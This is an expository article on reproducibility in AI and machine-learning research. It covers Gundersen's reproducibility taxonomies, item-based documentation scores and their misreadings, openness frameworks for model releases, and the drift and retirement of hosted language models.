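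The change in numbering is visible in reports of one study. Gundersen and several colleagues tried to reproduce 30 highly cited papers and excluded some because the data were not available. The slides for a talk, *How can we know it is shoulders we stand on?* (Gundersen, 2020), label the excluded 27% as R3. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) lists eight excluded papers, which is 27% of 30, as R1. One sentence in the published version still describes a search for authors' code as a way to find out whether a study is "of type R1", which fits only the 2018 numbering.

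In *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research*, Semmelrock, Kopeinik and colleagues (2023) used the 2018 degrees and wrote that R3 gives the most general results. A year later, largely the same group used the 2021 types in another survey and attributed the most general results to R1. Their view had not changed, but a reader who took one sentence from each survey would think it had reversed.

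The 2018 degrees describe what a repeat experiment changes, whereas the 2021 types describe what the original authors shared, so renumbering the degrees would not turn one scheme into the other. If a team downloads a paper's text, code and data but writes its own code instead of using the original, the repeat is R2 in the 2018 scheme because it combines a new implementation with the original data. The paper is still R4 in the 2021 scheme because its authors shared all three.

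Gundersen defines the types somewhat inconsistently. The text of the 2021 article defines them by the documentation that the second team uses, but the figure caption refers to the documentation that the original team shares. The later essay again uses what the second team relied on. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) treats the types as levels of documentation that determine which kinds of validation are feasible. That reading is the most practical for ranking papers, because a paper then has a type as soon as it is published, before anyone has tried to reproduce it. From here on, a 2021 type refers to the documentation that the original team shared.

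### Four combinations, then sixteen

Every paper includes text, but its code and data may each be shared or not. The four possible combinations are the four types in the 2021 taxonomy.

One combination of text, code and data clearly ranks above another if it includes everything in the other and something more. Text alone therefore ranks lowest, and text with both code and data ranks highest. Text with code and text with data cannot be ranked against each other this way, because each includes something the other lacks. This makes the ranking a partial order.

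The digit study shows why the two cannot be ranked in general. An engineer who wants to sort mail would probably prefer the code, which shows exactly how each image was centered and can be used to run both networks on other handwriting. Without the digits, though, the engineer cannot check the published error rates. A researcher who wants to beat the published score would prefer the digits, because the researcher can then test a new network on the same images and compare error rates, even if this means guessing at any step the paper leaves out.

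The numbers R2 and R3 make data seem to outrank code, but Gundersen does not argue that they do. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues did put papers with code but no data in R1, together with papers that had only text. That made sense for their project because they had decided not to try to reproduce any paper with closed data.

Coakley and colleagues found that 64% of empirical papers in 2024 had both open code and an open dataset, while 4% had neither. In total, 91% had open data and 69% had open code, so 27% had data but no code and 5% had code but no data. Almost a third of the papers therefore had one of these last two combinations, which cannot be ranked against each other.

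A single scale avoids the problem by following one path from text alone to text, code and data. Peng's scale adds code first and then data, so it has no level for text and data without code. The 2018 degrees, read as lists of required documentation, add data before code and therefore leave out text and code without data. Tatman and colleagues add code and data together, which leaves out both intermediate combinations.

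There are many more paths if authors can also release the computing environment and the weights. Four artifacts, each released or not, make 2⁴ = 16 combinations, which form 120 pairs. A pair has a ranking only if one combination contains the other. Each artifact is then in both combinations, in neither, or only in the larger one, which gives 3⁴ = 81 arrangements. In 16 of these the two combinations are identical, so 65 pairs have a ranking. The other 55, nearly half, do not.

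A scale that adds the four artifacts one at a time can do so in 24 orders, each of which includes only five of the 16 possible combinations. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce papers, adds the weights last. Papers in its lowest tier lack code, those in the middle tier have code and data but no weights, and those in the top tier have all three. The environment does not affect the tier. The life-science standards require the weights from bronze upward, so they and Tatman and colleagues' scale could rank two papers in opposite orders if one shares a container but no weights and the other shares weights but no container.

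### Does sharing less make a result more general?

Gundersen claims in a 2021 article that the generality of the results increases as the original investigators share less. Semmelrock and colleagues repeat the claim in their 2024 survey, writing that the text-only type "leads to strong generalizability".

Drummond (2009) argued in *Replicability is not Reproducibility* that a second experiment has more power the more it differs from the first, and gave the speed of light as an example. In the 1670s, Ole Rømer noticed that the timing of the eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and concluded that light takes time to travel. Many astronomers instead attributed the timing to something peculiar to Jupiter and its moons, and repeating Rømer's observations exactly would not have settled the dispute. Most scientists accepted his conclusion only after 1729, when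 James Bradley found evidence for it in the apparent movement of stars, which had nothing to do with Jupiter.

A reimplementation is stronger evidence than a rerun for the same reason. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a good score comes from the method ($M$) or from a quirk in the authors' code ($Q$). After a successful attempt $S$, the odds become

$$\frac{P(M \mid S)}{P(Q \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid M)}{P(S \mid Q)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(Q)}$$

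Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reported score is equally likely to come from the method or from a quirk in the code. A rerun might succeed with probability 0.9 in either case, since the quirk is still in the code, so its success leaves the odds at one to one. A reimplementation might succeed with probability 0.6 if the method works and 0.1 if the score came from the quirk. Its success raises the odds to six to one, or a probability of about 86% that the method produced the score.

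All of this evidence comes from the attempt to reproduce the result. If the authors withhold their code and nobody writes a new version, the odds remain one to one, and the result is no more general than when it was published. Gundersen's claim holds for a result that another team has already reproduced from less documentation, but not for a paper just because its authors released less. Gundersen, Gil and Aha (2018) make this condition explicit in *On Reproducible AI*, writing that the results are more general "if" independent researchers reproduce them. Gundersen and Kjensmo go further and call results published without data or code the least trustworthy, because readers cannot see the evidence for them.

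Withholding can even weaken the evidence from a reimplementation. If the text is too vague to work from, an honest attempt will often fail even when the method is sound. Suppose vagueness cuts the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.2 if the method is sound, and from 0.1 to about 0.03 if it isn't. A success still favors the method by six to one, but it is much rarer. A failure lowers a reader's confidence in the method from 50% to only 45%, compared with 31% if the text had been clear.

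A reader who has the text, code and data can still choose to reimplement. Gundersen points out that full sharing makes it possible to change one part of an experiment and keep the rest the same. In the digit study, someone could rewrite just the code that centers the images, or swap the order of two preprocessing steps, and see whether the convolutional network still performs best. A team with only the text has to change everything at once. However, people who look at the code may copy its mistakes. They can avoid this by writing their own version from the text first and opening the original code only to find out why the results differ.

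Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest that authors can "enforce" a difference between the two experiments by providing less documentation. They mention this next to Drummond's argument, but Drummond did not propose it. He thought collecting everyone's code and scripts was too much work for too little benefit, though he accepted that there might be other good reasons for collecting them.

Authors have a motive to like the idea, however. Gundersen, Gil and Aha describe a conflict of interest in which independent researchers want more documentation because it saves them effort and increases their trust, while the original authors save effort by writing less and can hope that someone will reproduce the result anyway and show that it is general. An author who withholds code for this reason leaves other researchers to do the work of testing whether the result is general.

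Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, make a better case for withholding code, based on how researchers behave. People who can download a working program seldom rebuild it. Without a program, a method spreads only when others manage to build it from the paper, so every new user tests the description. Releasing code also lets authors leave awkward details out of the text, since reviewers can see that the program works without checking that it does what the paper describes.

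Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, an influential 2013 method that represents words as lists of numbers. Many researchers used the released code, or direct translations of it, to study why the method worked. Six years passed before anyone publicly documented that the code does not follow the steps described in the paper. Raff and Farris think the field would have been better off in the long run without the code, because failed attempts to rebuild word2vec would have forced its authors to correct the paper.

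That might have happened, but failed attempts often go unpublished, and without the code, nobody outside the original group could have identified the mismatch by comparing the code with the paper. The method, which Raff and Farris agree was valuable, might also have been forgotten. They admit that they lack good evidence for this part of their argument and are not sure how to design an experiment to get it. They also say that withholding code is not usually better.

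The behavior they describe is still a problem, because the freedom to reimplement achieves little if nobody uses it. Their proposed changes do not require authors to withhold anything. They want every major conference to have a track for reproducibility research, with rewards for researchers who do it and clear instructions for reviewers. When they wrote, they knew of only one such track, at the SIGIR conference on information retrieval, and they considered its scope too narrow.

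## Scoring a paper by the items it documents

A paper's level or type depends mainly on which files its authors shared, not on how much its text explains. Two papers that share no files are both text only, even if one lists every hyperparameter and library version and the other lists none. In the 2018 article that introduced the three degrees, Gundersen and Kjensmo tried to measure such differences by checking each paper for 16 items and turning the answers into scores.

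### Sixteen items and six scores

The items are grouped into method, data and experiment. The table shows the share of papers that documented each item in a survey of 400 conference papers. Most of the figures come from Kjensmo's master's thesis, *Research method in AI* (2017), which supplied the survey's data. The rest come from counts that Coakley and colleagues published later.

| Group | Item | Share of papers |
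|---|---|---|
| Method | Problem the research addresses | 46.5% |
| | Objective or goal | 20.2% |
| | Research method | 1.3% |
| | Research question | 5.0% |
| | Pseudocode | 54.5% |
| Data | Training data shared | 56.2% |
| | Validation data shared | 16.5% |
| | Test data shared | 29.8% |
| | Results (the program's output) shared | 3.7% |
| Experiment | Hypothesis | 4.3% |
| | Prediction | 1.0% |
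| | Source code of the method | 8.0% |
| | Hardware | 27.4% |
| | Software dependencies | 16.0% |
| | Experiment setup, including hyperparameters | 68.6% |
| | Source code of the experiment | 5.5% |

The figures for training and validation data exclude papers that needed no such data. These figures are much higher than those for code because a paper could get credit for the data items by using a public dataset.

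Let Method, Data and Exp be the fractions of each group's items that a paper documents. The three graded scores are

$$R1D = \frac{\delta_1 \text{Method} + \delta_2 \text{Data} + \delta_3 \text{Exp}}{\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \delta_3}$$

$$R2D = \frac{\delta_1 \text{Method} + \delta_2 \text{Data}}{\delta_1 + \delta_2}$$

$$R3D = \text{Method}$$

where the δs are weights for the groups. Gundersen and Kjensmo set every weight to 1 and counted all items within a group equally. They also defined three strict scores, R1, R2 and R3, which are either true or false. R3 is true if a paper has all five method items, R2 if it has all nine method and data items, and R1 if it has all 16. As with the 2018 degrees, R1 requires the most documentation.

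Suppose a paper names its problem and includes pseudocode (2 of 5 method items), uses public training and test sets (2 of 4 data items), and lists its hyperparameters, hardware and library versions (3 of 7 experiment items). It fails all three strict tests, and its graded scores are

$$R1D = \frac{0.40 + 0.50 + 0.43}{3} \approx 0.44, \qquad R2D = \frac{0.40 + 0.50}{2} = 0.45, \qquad R3D = 0.40$$

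The authors then add a sentence stating their hypothesis that the new method will make fewer errors than the old one. The paper now documents 4 of 7 experiment items, and its R1D rises to 0.49, although readers have no more files than before. Releasing the method's source code would have raised the score by the same amount.

Stating the research question would have raised the score even more. Each group contributes a third of R1D, but the groups differ in size, so a method item is worth 1/15 of the score, a data item 1/12 and an experiment item 1/21. The research question, a method item, therefore counts 1.4 times as much as the code, an experiment item.

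A paper with no released files can still score an R1D of 0.57 if it documents all five method items and the five experiment items that need only text. A paper with all its data and code released, and with the settings and library versions recorded in the files, would score 0.52 if it omitted the pseudocode, the hardware and every sentence about problems, goals or hypotheses. R1D can therefore rank a paper with no files above one with all of them, which none of the availability-based schemes would do.

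Some experiments, such as a test of a planning program that does not learn, need no training or validation data. For these papers, Gundersen and Kjensmo set "the δi weight" to 0. Taken literally, this rule removes the whole data group, so R2D no longer measures data and equals R3D. The rule matters because 140 of the survey's 325 empirical papers had no training set to share. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) uses a simpler method. It divides the number of items marked "yes" by the number marked "yes" or "no", which excludes only the inapplicable items.

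### The survey of 400 papers

Gundersen and Kjensmo took 100 papers from each of four meetings of leading conferences, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in 2013 and 2016 and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conference in 2014 and 2016. They scored the 325 that reported experiments and left out the 75 theoretical papers.

Kjensmo estimated that each paper would take 10 to 12 minutes to score. The procedure was to skim the abstract, search the file for words such as "problem" and "hypothesis", and check the context of each match. Mentions of hardware were found by searching for terms such as "GPU" and "Intel". A "4-core CPU" was too vague to count, but a processor's model name was enough. Software counted only if the paper or its code gave the version number.

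| Conference | Mean R1D | Mean R2D | Mean R3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJCAI 2013 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| AAAI 2014 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| IJCAI 2016 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| AAAI 2016 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| All four | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The average paper therefore documented about a quarter of what each score required. The three overall means are too close to rank with confidence, given their margins of error of 0.01 to 0.02.

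No paper passed any of the strict tests. All three require every method item, and only five of the 400 papers named their research method, so at most five could have passed. Kjensmo had applied a different test to the same papers, which required the code for the method and the experiment, along with any training, validation and test data the experiment needed. Ten papers, or 3.1% of the empirical ones, passed it. The strict scores are zero because of statements missing from the papers' text, so a reader interested mainly in whether code and data are available would do better to use the 3.1% figure.

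Gundersen and Kjensmo looked for change over time by comparing the combined 2013 and 2014 papers with those from 2016. The mean R1D rose significantly, from 0.21 to 0.27. The rise in R2D from 0.23 to 0.27 was not statistically significant, and R3D stayed at 0.26. They concluded that documentation had improved overall.

The evidence for this is weak. Most of the rise in R1D happened at IJCAI, where the mean rose from 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.21 to 0.23 at AAAI. The 2013 IJCAI sample was also not fully random. According to Kjensmo, it included 58 papers (50 according to the 2018 article) that Gundersen had already surveyed from the conference's software agents track. Most of the empirical papers in that year's sample had no training data to share, so they were a different kind of paper from those in the 2016 sample. The thesis compared the conferences item by item, found no observable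 improvement and rejected the hypothesis that the later article accepted.

### Counting only explicit mentions

The reviewers gave credit for six of the 16 items (problem, objective, research method, research question, hypothesis and prediction) only if the paper used the term itself. A sentence beginning "To address this problem, we propose" earned credit for the problem item, but a long description of the same problem without the word "problem" did not.

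Gundersen and Kjensmo acknowledged that readers could dispute this rule and gave two reasons for it. First, clear criteria made the review faster and less subjective, so they could cover enough papers for a small margin of error. Second, they believed that authors should name their hypothesis or goal because doing so removes ambiguity. Their own abstract does this, with labeled parts for the objective, hypotheses and method.

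The drawback is that the survey partly measured word choice. The reviewers also recorded whether each paper named its contribution, although this did not count toward the scores. Kjensmo saw contributions in almost all the papers, but only 46.8% used the word. If the problem item worked the same way, its 46.5% share is a serious undercount.

The explicit-mention rule caused problems again when Coakley and colleagues used the 400 papers to test whether a language model could do the reviewing. On the problem item, the model's answers matched the human reviewers' for only 59% of papers, while always answering "no" would have matched for 53.5%. They dropped all six explicit-mention items from their larger study because four were too rare to test the model on and the model was not reliable enough on the other two. They kept seven items: pseudocode, open code, open datasets, dataset splits, hardware,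 software and experiment setup. The share of empirical papers with at least five of these rose from 8% in 2014 to 43% in 2024, which is much better evidence of improvement than the 2018 survey had.

Kjensmo had meant the experiment setup item to cover the procedure for running the experiment, but admits that during the reviewing it became a check for whether the paper discussed hyperparameters. Papers satisfied this item more often than any other. A paper could satisfy it without giving enough detail for anyone to run the experiment, and the reviewers did not try to run the experiments themselves.

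### What the 26% measures

The survey's best-known number is its mean R3D of 0.26, which later papers often wrongly cite as the share of AI research that can be reproduced. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, reproduced 63.5% of a set of papers and called this significantly better than the survey's "26% reproducibility". Gundersen and colleagues made the same mistake when they tried to reproduce 30 highly cited papers, writing that the 2018 survey had indirectly estimated the reproducibility of AAAI and IJCAI research at 26%.

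The 26% is an average share of items, and it says nothing about how many papers anyone could reproduce. R3D is the fraction of the five method items that a paper documents, so its mean should be close to the average of their five shares in the table:

$$\frac{46.5 + 20.2 + 1.3 + 5.0 + 54.5}{5} = 25.5\%$$

(The small difference from 26% arises partly because four of these shares include the theoretical papers.) Pseudocode and the word "problem" account for about four-fifths of the total. Code and data are not counted, so the figure would still have been 26% if every paper in the survey had come with complete code and data.

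The papers scored 26% on average, but none of them passed by the survey's own strict standard. No one had tried to reproduce any of the papers, either. Kjensmo says the survey "merely investigates the availability of materials deemed necessary to attempt a reproduction".

The 2018 article encourages the misreading by calling its measures reproducibility metrics and concluding that documentation practices "render most of the reported research results irreproducible". Other papers have cited it correctly. Albertoni and colleagues point out that the reviewers only checked whether the items were present in the text. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) likewise describes the result as 20–30% of the necessary variables per paper. A different name for the score would help. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* calls its version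 "completeness", which readers are unlikely to mistake for a success rate.

### Were these the right items?

Raff's more basic objection was that Gundersen and Kjensmo chose their items from the literature and defined a paper's reproducibility as a function of them without knowing whether the items affect anyone's chances of reproducing a result. Even when cited correctly, a low score might mean that a paper is hard to reproduce, or only that it lacks items that make little difference.

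The usefulness of some items, such as the hyperparameters, hardly needs testing. It is much less obvious that a reader who already understands the authors' aim needs to see the words "research question". When Raff tried to reimplement papers, success had a statistically significant relationship with whether the paper specified hyperparameters, but not with whether it specified the hardware.

The objection applies most strongly to the weights. Gundersen and Kjensmo allowed for other weights but had no data on outcomes to guide the choice, which can change which paper ranks higher. With equal weights, the paper without any files scored 0.57 and the one with all its files scored 0.52. If the data group counts double, the first paper scores 0.43 and the second 0.64. The survey's findings are consistent with both sets of weights, so the scores are more useful as a list of what authors leave out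 than as a ranking of papers.

Most later research has the same limitation. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026), a study of reproducibility in computational social science, observes that most existing work on checklists and documentation evaluates the quality of reporting rather than whether anyone obtained the results again.

### An audit of defect prediction in 2026

Researchers still score papers item by item. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (January 2026), Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues examined studies of programs that learn to predict which parts of software are likely to contain bugs. They estimated that about 1,585 such studies appeared between 2019 and 2023 and sampled 101 of them, about 20 from each year. Two reviewers read each paper independently and resolved their disagreements afterward.

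They adapted a list of 27 yes-or-no questions by González-Barahona and Robles. The list divides a study into five elements: the raw data, the tools for extracting data from it, the processed dataset, the analysis tools and the results. For each element, the reviewers asked whether

- the paper identifies it
- the description is detailed enough
- other researchers can easily obtain it
- it is likely to remain available
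- they could adapt it to a new setting.

Two further questions ask whether the paper identifies and describes its parameters. The score is the number of "yes" answers divided by 27.

This list avoids some of the problems with the 2018 items. Adding the word "hypothesis" doesn't raise a paper's score, and a dataset on a personal web page can score lower than one in a permanent archive. But a paper can still earn points for other people's work. Almost all the studies used existing datasets, many from one repository, Promise, and 10 of the 27 questions are about raw or processed data.

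Scores ranged from 0.04 to 1.0, with a median of 0.52, or 14 of 27 questions. Forty-two papers scored below half, which Destefanis and colleagues classified as unacceptably low. While 66.3% of the papers linked to or specifically referenced their data, only 18.8% linked to their analysis code. Of the 67 papers with links, 24 had at least one dead link, although the oldest papers were only about five years old.

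Journal papers had a median score of 0.56 and conference papers 0.43, a difference of about three and a half questions. Destefanis and colleagues suggest that this is because journals allow more pages and put papers through several rounds of review. Longer papers tended to score higher, but with many exceptions (the correlation was 0.42). Papers with higher scores were only slightly more likely to attract citations.

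Raff's objection applies here too, because the audit did not test whether papers with high scores are easier to reproduce. Destefanis and colleagues call their equal weights a simplifying assumption and trust the scores to show only large differences between papers. The difference between 0.04 and 0.52 almost certainly matters to someone trying to repeat the work, but scores of 0.50 and 0.54 differ by a single question, and which question it is probably matters more than the difference in score.

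The audit also checked each paper for nine specific faults, five in the design of the experiment and four in the reporting. It found 427 faults, with a median of four per paper, and only one paper had none. The most common design fault, in 68 papers, was relying on a misleading metric. For example, if 5% of a program's files contain bugs, a model that labels every file as bug-free is 95% accurate but finds no bugs. Another 31 papers either did not test their models on data kept out of training or did not make clear whether they had.

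The reporting faults included a low score on the 27 questions, missing links to data or code, and a paywall. Destefanis and colleagues found that the number of reporting faults in a paper was essentially independent of the number of design faults, so a reader could not tell from a paper's documentation whether the experiment was well designed.

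## Trained weights and hosted models

None of the 27 questions in the defect-prediction audit is about the trained model, and the 2021 types also omit it. The omission matters little when a reader can train a new copy in an afternoon, but it matters much more for large language models, because few readers could afford to train one on such enormous collections of text. Many papers now study a model that another organization trained, and some study one that nobody outside a company can download.

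### Training code and inference code

Researchers call the use of a finished model on new examples inference, and it needs different code from training. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe three common cases of code access:

- The authors release no code.
- They release the weights and the inference code, but not the training code.
- They release both training and inference code, and possibly some weights.

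They call weights with inference code a compromise that the field usually accepts from companies, while it expects academics to release everything.

Suppose a team claims that a new training method raises an image classifier's accuracy to 90%, and releases the weights, the inference code and the test images. A reader can run the model and get 90% within minutes, with little of the random variation that retraining introduces. But the reader can't tell whether the new method produced the improvement, because the team may have used extra training data, or trained twenty networks and kept the best. If the team had released the training code and data without the weights, the reader could test the method, but would have to do the training and would end up with a slightly different model.

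"Data" is ambiguous in the same way, because the team in this example released its evaluation data but not its training data. The 2021 types have one column for code and one for data, so an assessor has to decide whether part of each is enough. Gundersen and colleagues faced a similar choice when they tried to reproduce 30 highly cited papers. They treated a paper as R3 (text and data) if its authors had shared their code only as a compiled program, which a computer can run but a person cannot easily read. Weights are similar, because a reader can run them without seeing how the team made them. But calling this paper R3 would give its authors no credit for letting readers check the 90%.

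### Run, Retrain and Reimplement

Salunkhe and colleagues include weights in RECLAIM, their benchmark for AI agents, and name its tiers after the work that remains to be done.

| Tier | What the authors released | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and weights | Run or evaluate what is there |
| Retrain | Code and data, but no weights | Train the model, then evaluate it |
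| Reimplement | No code, though the datasets are public | Write the code from the paper, then run the experiment |

An artifact counts as available only if an automated tool can reach it, so anything behind a paywall, sign-up form or permission request counts as missing. This is stricter than the life-science standards, which allow controlled access to sensitive data. Salunkhe and colleagues set aside papers with blocked artifacts, so a paper with code but no accessible data would not get a tier.

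Salunkhe and colleagues also chose one result per paper, from the experiment that needs the least computing but still supports the central claim. For SharpZO, a method for adapting models that handle both images and text, the agent has to reach 79.42% accuracy, within a tolerance, on one set of test images. Choosing a single result limits the computing needed, which matters most when the agent has to train a model itself, as with the 44% of verified papers in the Retrain tier. They capped each experiment at 96 hours on an H100, a powerful graphics chip. Only 20 of the 100 papers in the benchmark gave enough information to take the computing time directly from the text.

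Agents unsurprisingly did worst on the Reimplement tier, but an easier tier does not always allow a better test of a paper's claim. If the claim is about a training method, an agent that only evaluates the released weights can reproduce the reported result without testing the claim.

### Grading the model itself

Researchers who study a model that someone else trained can usually share only what its developer has released. Several schemes therefore grade models instead of papers. For example, Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, publishes OLMo's weights, training data and code, while Meta let people download Llama 2's weights but did not release its training data.

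White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, list 17 components of a model release and group them into three classes, each of which includes the one before:

- **Class III, Open Model:** the model's architecture, its final weights, and documentation of the model, its data and its test results.
- **Class II, Open Tooling:** also the code for training, inference and evaluation, and the evaluation data.
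- **Class I, Open Science:** also the training datasets, the preprocessing code, a research paper, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

Components also need an open license, which lets anyone use, change and share them without restriction. White and colleagues exempt the raw training datasets in Class I. A developer can drop a component with a restrictive license and accept a lower class, but not the weights, which every class requires. Llama 2's license restricts how people may use the model, so Llama 2 does not qualify for any class. OLMo belongs in Class I, provided that Ai2's release includes the checkpoints and all the required documents under open licenses.

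The Open Source Initiative, in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, takes a pass-or-fail approach. The organization maintains the standard definition of open-source software, and its AI definition requires the weights, the code for preparing the data and training the model, and all the training data that the developer can legally share. The rule for the data depends on its legal status:

- Developers must share data that anyone may copy and pass on.
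- If others can inspect the data online or obtain it, perhaps for a fee, developers must explain where to get it.
- If developers cannot share the data, as with medical records, they must describe in detail what it is and how they collected it.

The description has to be good enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. An article in All Things Open defends this rule on the grounds that European law lets developers train on some copyrighted material but not redistribute it. Critics reply that a model is not fully reproducible unless all its training data are available. The Open Source Initiative answers that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, and that its definition makes full reproducibility possible without requiring it.

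The critics are right that a description of the training data is not enough to rerun the training. A hospital could use a description of another hospital's records to assemble a similar dataset and train a similar model, but it could not check whether the original data produce the original weights. The Open Source Initiative was instead trying to work out what people need to modify a model. When volunteers tried out its definition, OLMo passed and Llama 2 failed, though the organization does not treat these results as certifications.

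Other groups give models a score. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* describes an index with six parts, each worth up to three points: access to the weights, access to the training data, disclosure of the method, and the license for each. The total, out of 18, is rescaled to 100. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave OLMo 89, the highest score at the index's launch. A model would score 33 if only its weights were released, under an unrestricted license.

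Because points are added up, a developer that kept the weights on its own servers but released all the data, code and methods could score 78, more than twice as much as one that released only the weights. Yet White and colleagues would not assign the first developer's model to any class, and it would fail the Open Source Initiative's definition.

Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) describe another index, which records 15 features of each model, grouped under availability, documentation and access. They say that Llama's developer markets it as open source although very little besides the weights is open. The August 27, 2026 version of the European Open Source AI Index lists 123 models, apparently from most to least open.

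| Scheme | OLMo | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model Openness Framework | Class I, if the release is complete | No class |
| Open Source AI Definition | Passed the volunteers' test | Failed |
| Artificial Analysis index | 89 out of 100 | At most 33 for the weights and their license |
| European Open Source AI Index | 4th of 123 | 103rd of 123 |

The schemes agree on these two models but not on gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with open weights and a permissive license but little other information. It ranks 61st in the European index, almost exactly in the middle. It could qualify for Class III if OpenAI supplied the required documentation, but it would still fail the Open Source AI Definition without its training code.

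### When the model stays on a company's servers

Researchers often use a hosted model, which runs on a company's computers and processes text sent through an application programming interface (API). If they release all their code, instructions and test questions, the paper is R4 in the 2021 numbering, and adding a container places it high on Tatman and colleagues' scale. But nobody can repeat the experiment once the company has replaced or withdrawn the model. The bronze standard avoids this problem by requiring the weights. Salunkhe and colleagues also excluded papers that depend on paid APIs, but they did so to limit costs.

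*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two ways a hosted model can drift. In version drift, the company changes how it delivers the same model, for example by adding a filter. In product drift, the company replaces or removes the model behind a name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, give the example of "deepseek-chat", a name DeepSeek has used for a series of different models since May 2024. DeepSeek announced at least one of these changes, but a paper that gives only the name does not identify the model.

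Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies' public documentation and APIs. All nine offered model names with dates or version numbers, but only five documented names that stay fixed to one snapshot of a model. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it served was the one in its published safety evaluations.

To find out how often hosted models change, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used a very cheap test. A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Some hosts report the highest of these probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour and asked for one token in reply. Because the probabilities vary slightly even between identical requests, they averaged each token's log probability over 24 requests, did the same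 for the next 24, and calculated

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $n$ is the number of different tokens and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the two averages for token $i$. They flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

Researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each one model at one host, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Their test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. No host confirmed a particular change, though one host, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

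Changes in a hosted model can be large, though a detectable change may be too small to affect a paper's conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. The well-known comparison of GPT-4 in March and June 2023 is weaker evidence of drift under one name because, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, it used two versions that were openly different.

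A model's retirement is easier to document. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched the abstracts of biomedical papers and found 8,931 uses of the 50 most common models. In 42% of these cases, the company had retired the model before the paper appeared or had scheduled its retirement within two years of publication. The delay in publishing is part of the problem. Anthropic offered Claude 3.5 Sonnet for about 16 months, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after its retirement.

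Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked eight models to list the rules in a set of instructions, repeating each request to see whether the list stayed the same. Within ten weeks, the host had withdrawn four of the eight, so the full study could no longer be rerun. A ninth model, from DeepSeek, had never returned a usable answer. Sarkar later suspected that the program had stopped waiting for its responses too soon, but could not check because the host had retired that model as well.

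In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 software-engineering papers from 2024 and found 18 that used OpenAI's models and seemed to include complete code and data. They managed to run five of the studies, of which they partly reproduced two and fully reproduced none. In one study, GPT-4 had correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages, but in 15 new runs it correctly translated between about 46% and 55%. When they reran another study, a method of adding information to the model's prompt now performed worse than the baseline at summarizing Python and PHP code, although it still helped slightly with Java.

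Ten of the 18 sets of artifacts did not specify an exact model version, so Angermeir and colleagues may have tested different models from those used in the original studies. Their failures to reproduce results therefore do not show that OpenAI changed its models silently. Retired models affected at least four of the 18 studies, while missing scripts and other files affected six. Most of the obstacles also occur in other software-engineering studies.

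If the company behind a hosted model does not disclose its training data, readers of a paper that uses the model cannot find out whether that data included the test questions, and the paper's authors may not be able to either. The model may have memorized the answers, which is a form of data leakage. Downloadable weights do not solve this problem unless the developer also releases the training data.

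### Pinned versions and saved outputs

Authors who use hosted models can still preserve part of the check by pinning the version, which means requesting a dated snapshot such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 instead of "GPT-4o". OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect a pinned model's outputs. Angermeir and colleagues had too few studies with exact versions to test this promise, but Chauvin and colleagues found no changes on the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored. Pinning therefore seems to prevent silent updates, at least at OpenAI, but providers can still retire a pinned model. For results that must remain repeatable for a long time, Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using models with downloadable weights and archiving the weights with the paper.

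The archive matters because choosing an open model is not enough to make results reproducible. Of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected, 34 were on models whose weights anyone could download, and the models in Sarkar's study were open too. Researchers who call an open model through someone else's server depend on that host, just as they would with a closed model. To avoid this, they have to run their own copy. If they don't, they can at least record exactly which weights the host claims to use.

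The other precaution is to save every answer the model gives. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors submit the saved answers with the code that scores them, so that reviewers can recalculate the published numbers without access to the model. In a small trial with five experienced reviewers, this took about five minutes for a short script and 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one.

Sarkar used such files to find problems with a study's results without collecting new answers from any model, so the same checks would be possible after a model has gone. Sarkar redrew the sample of instructions many times from the original results and ranked the models again each time. The least consistent model stayed last in 99% of the new rankings, but the top two each kept their places in only 68%, so the study could identify the least consistent model but not the most consistent. Combining repeated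 measurements in a different but equally reasonable way also changed the figures for four of the eight models.

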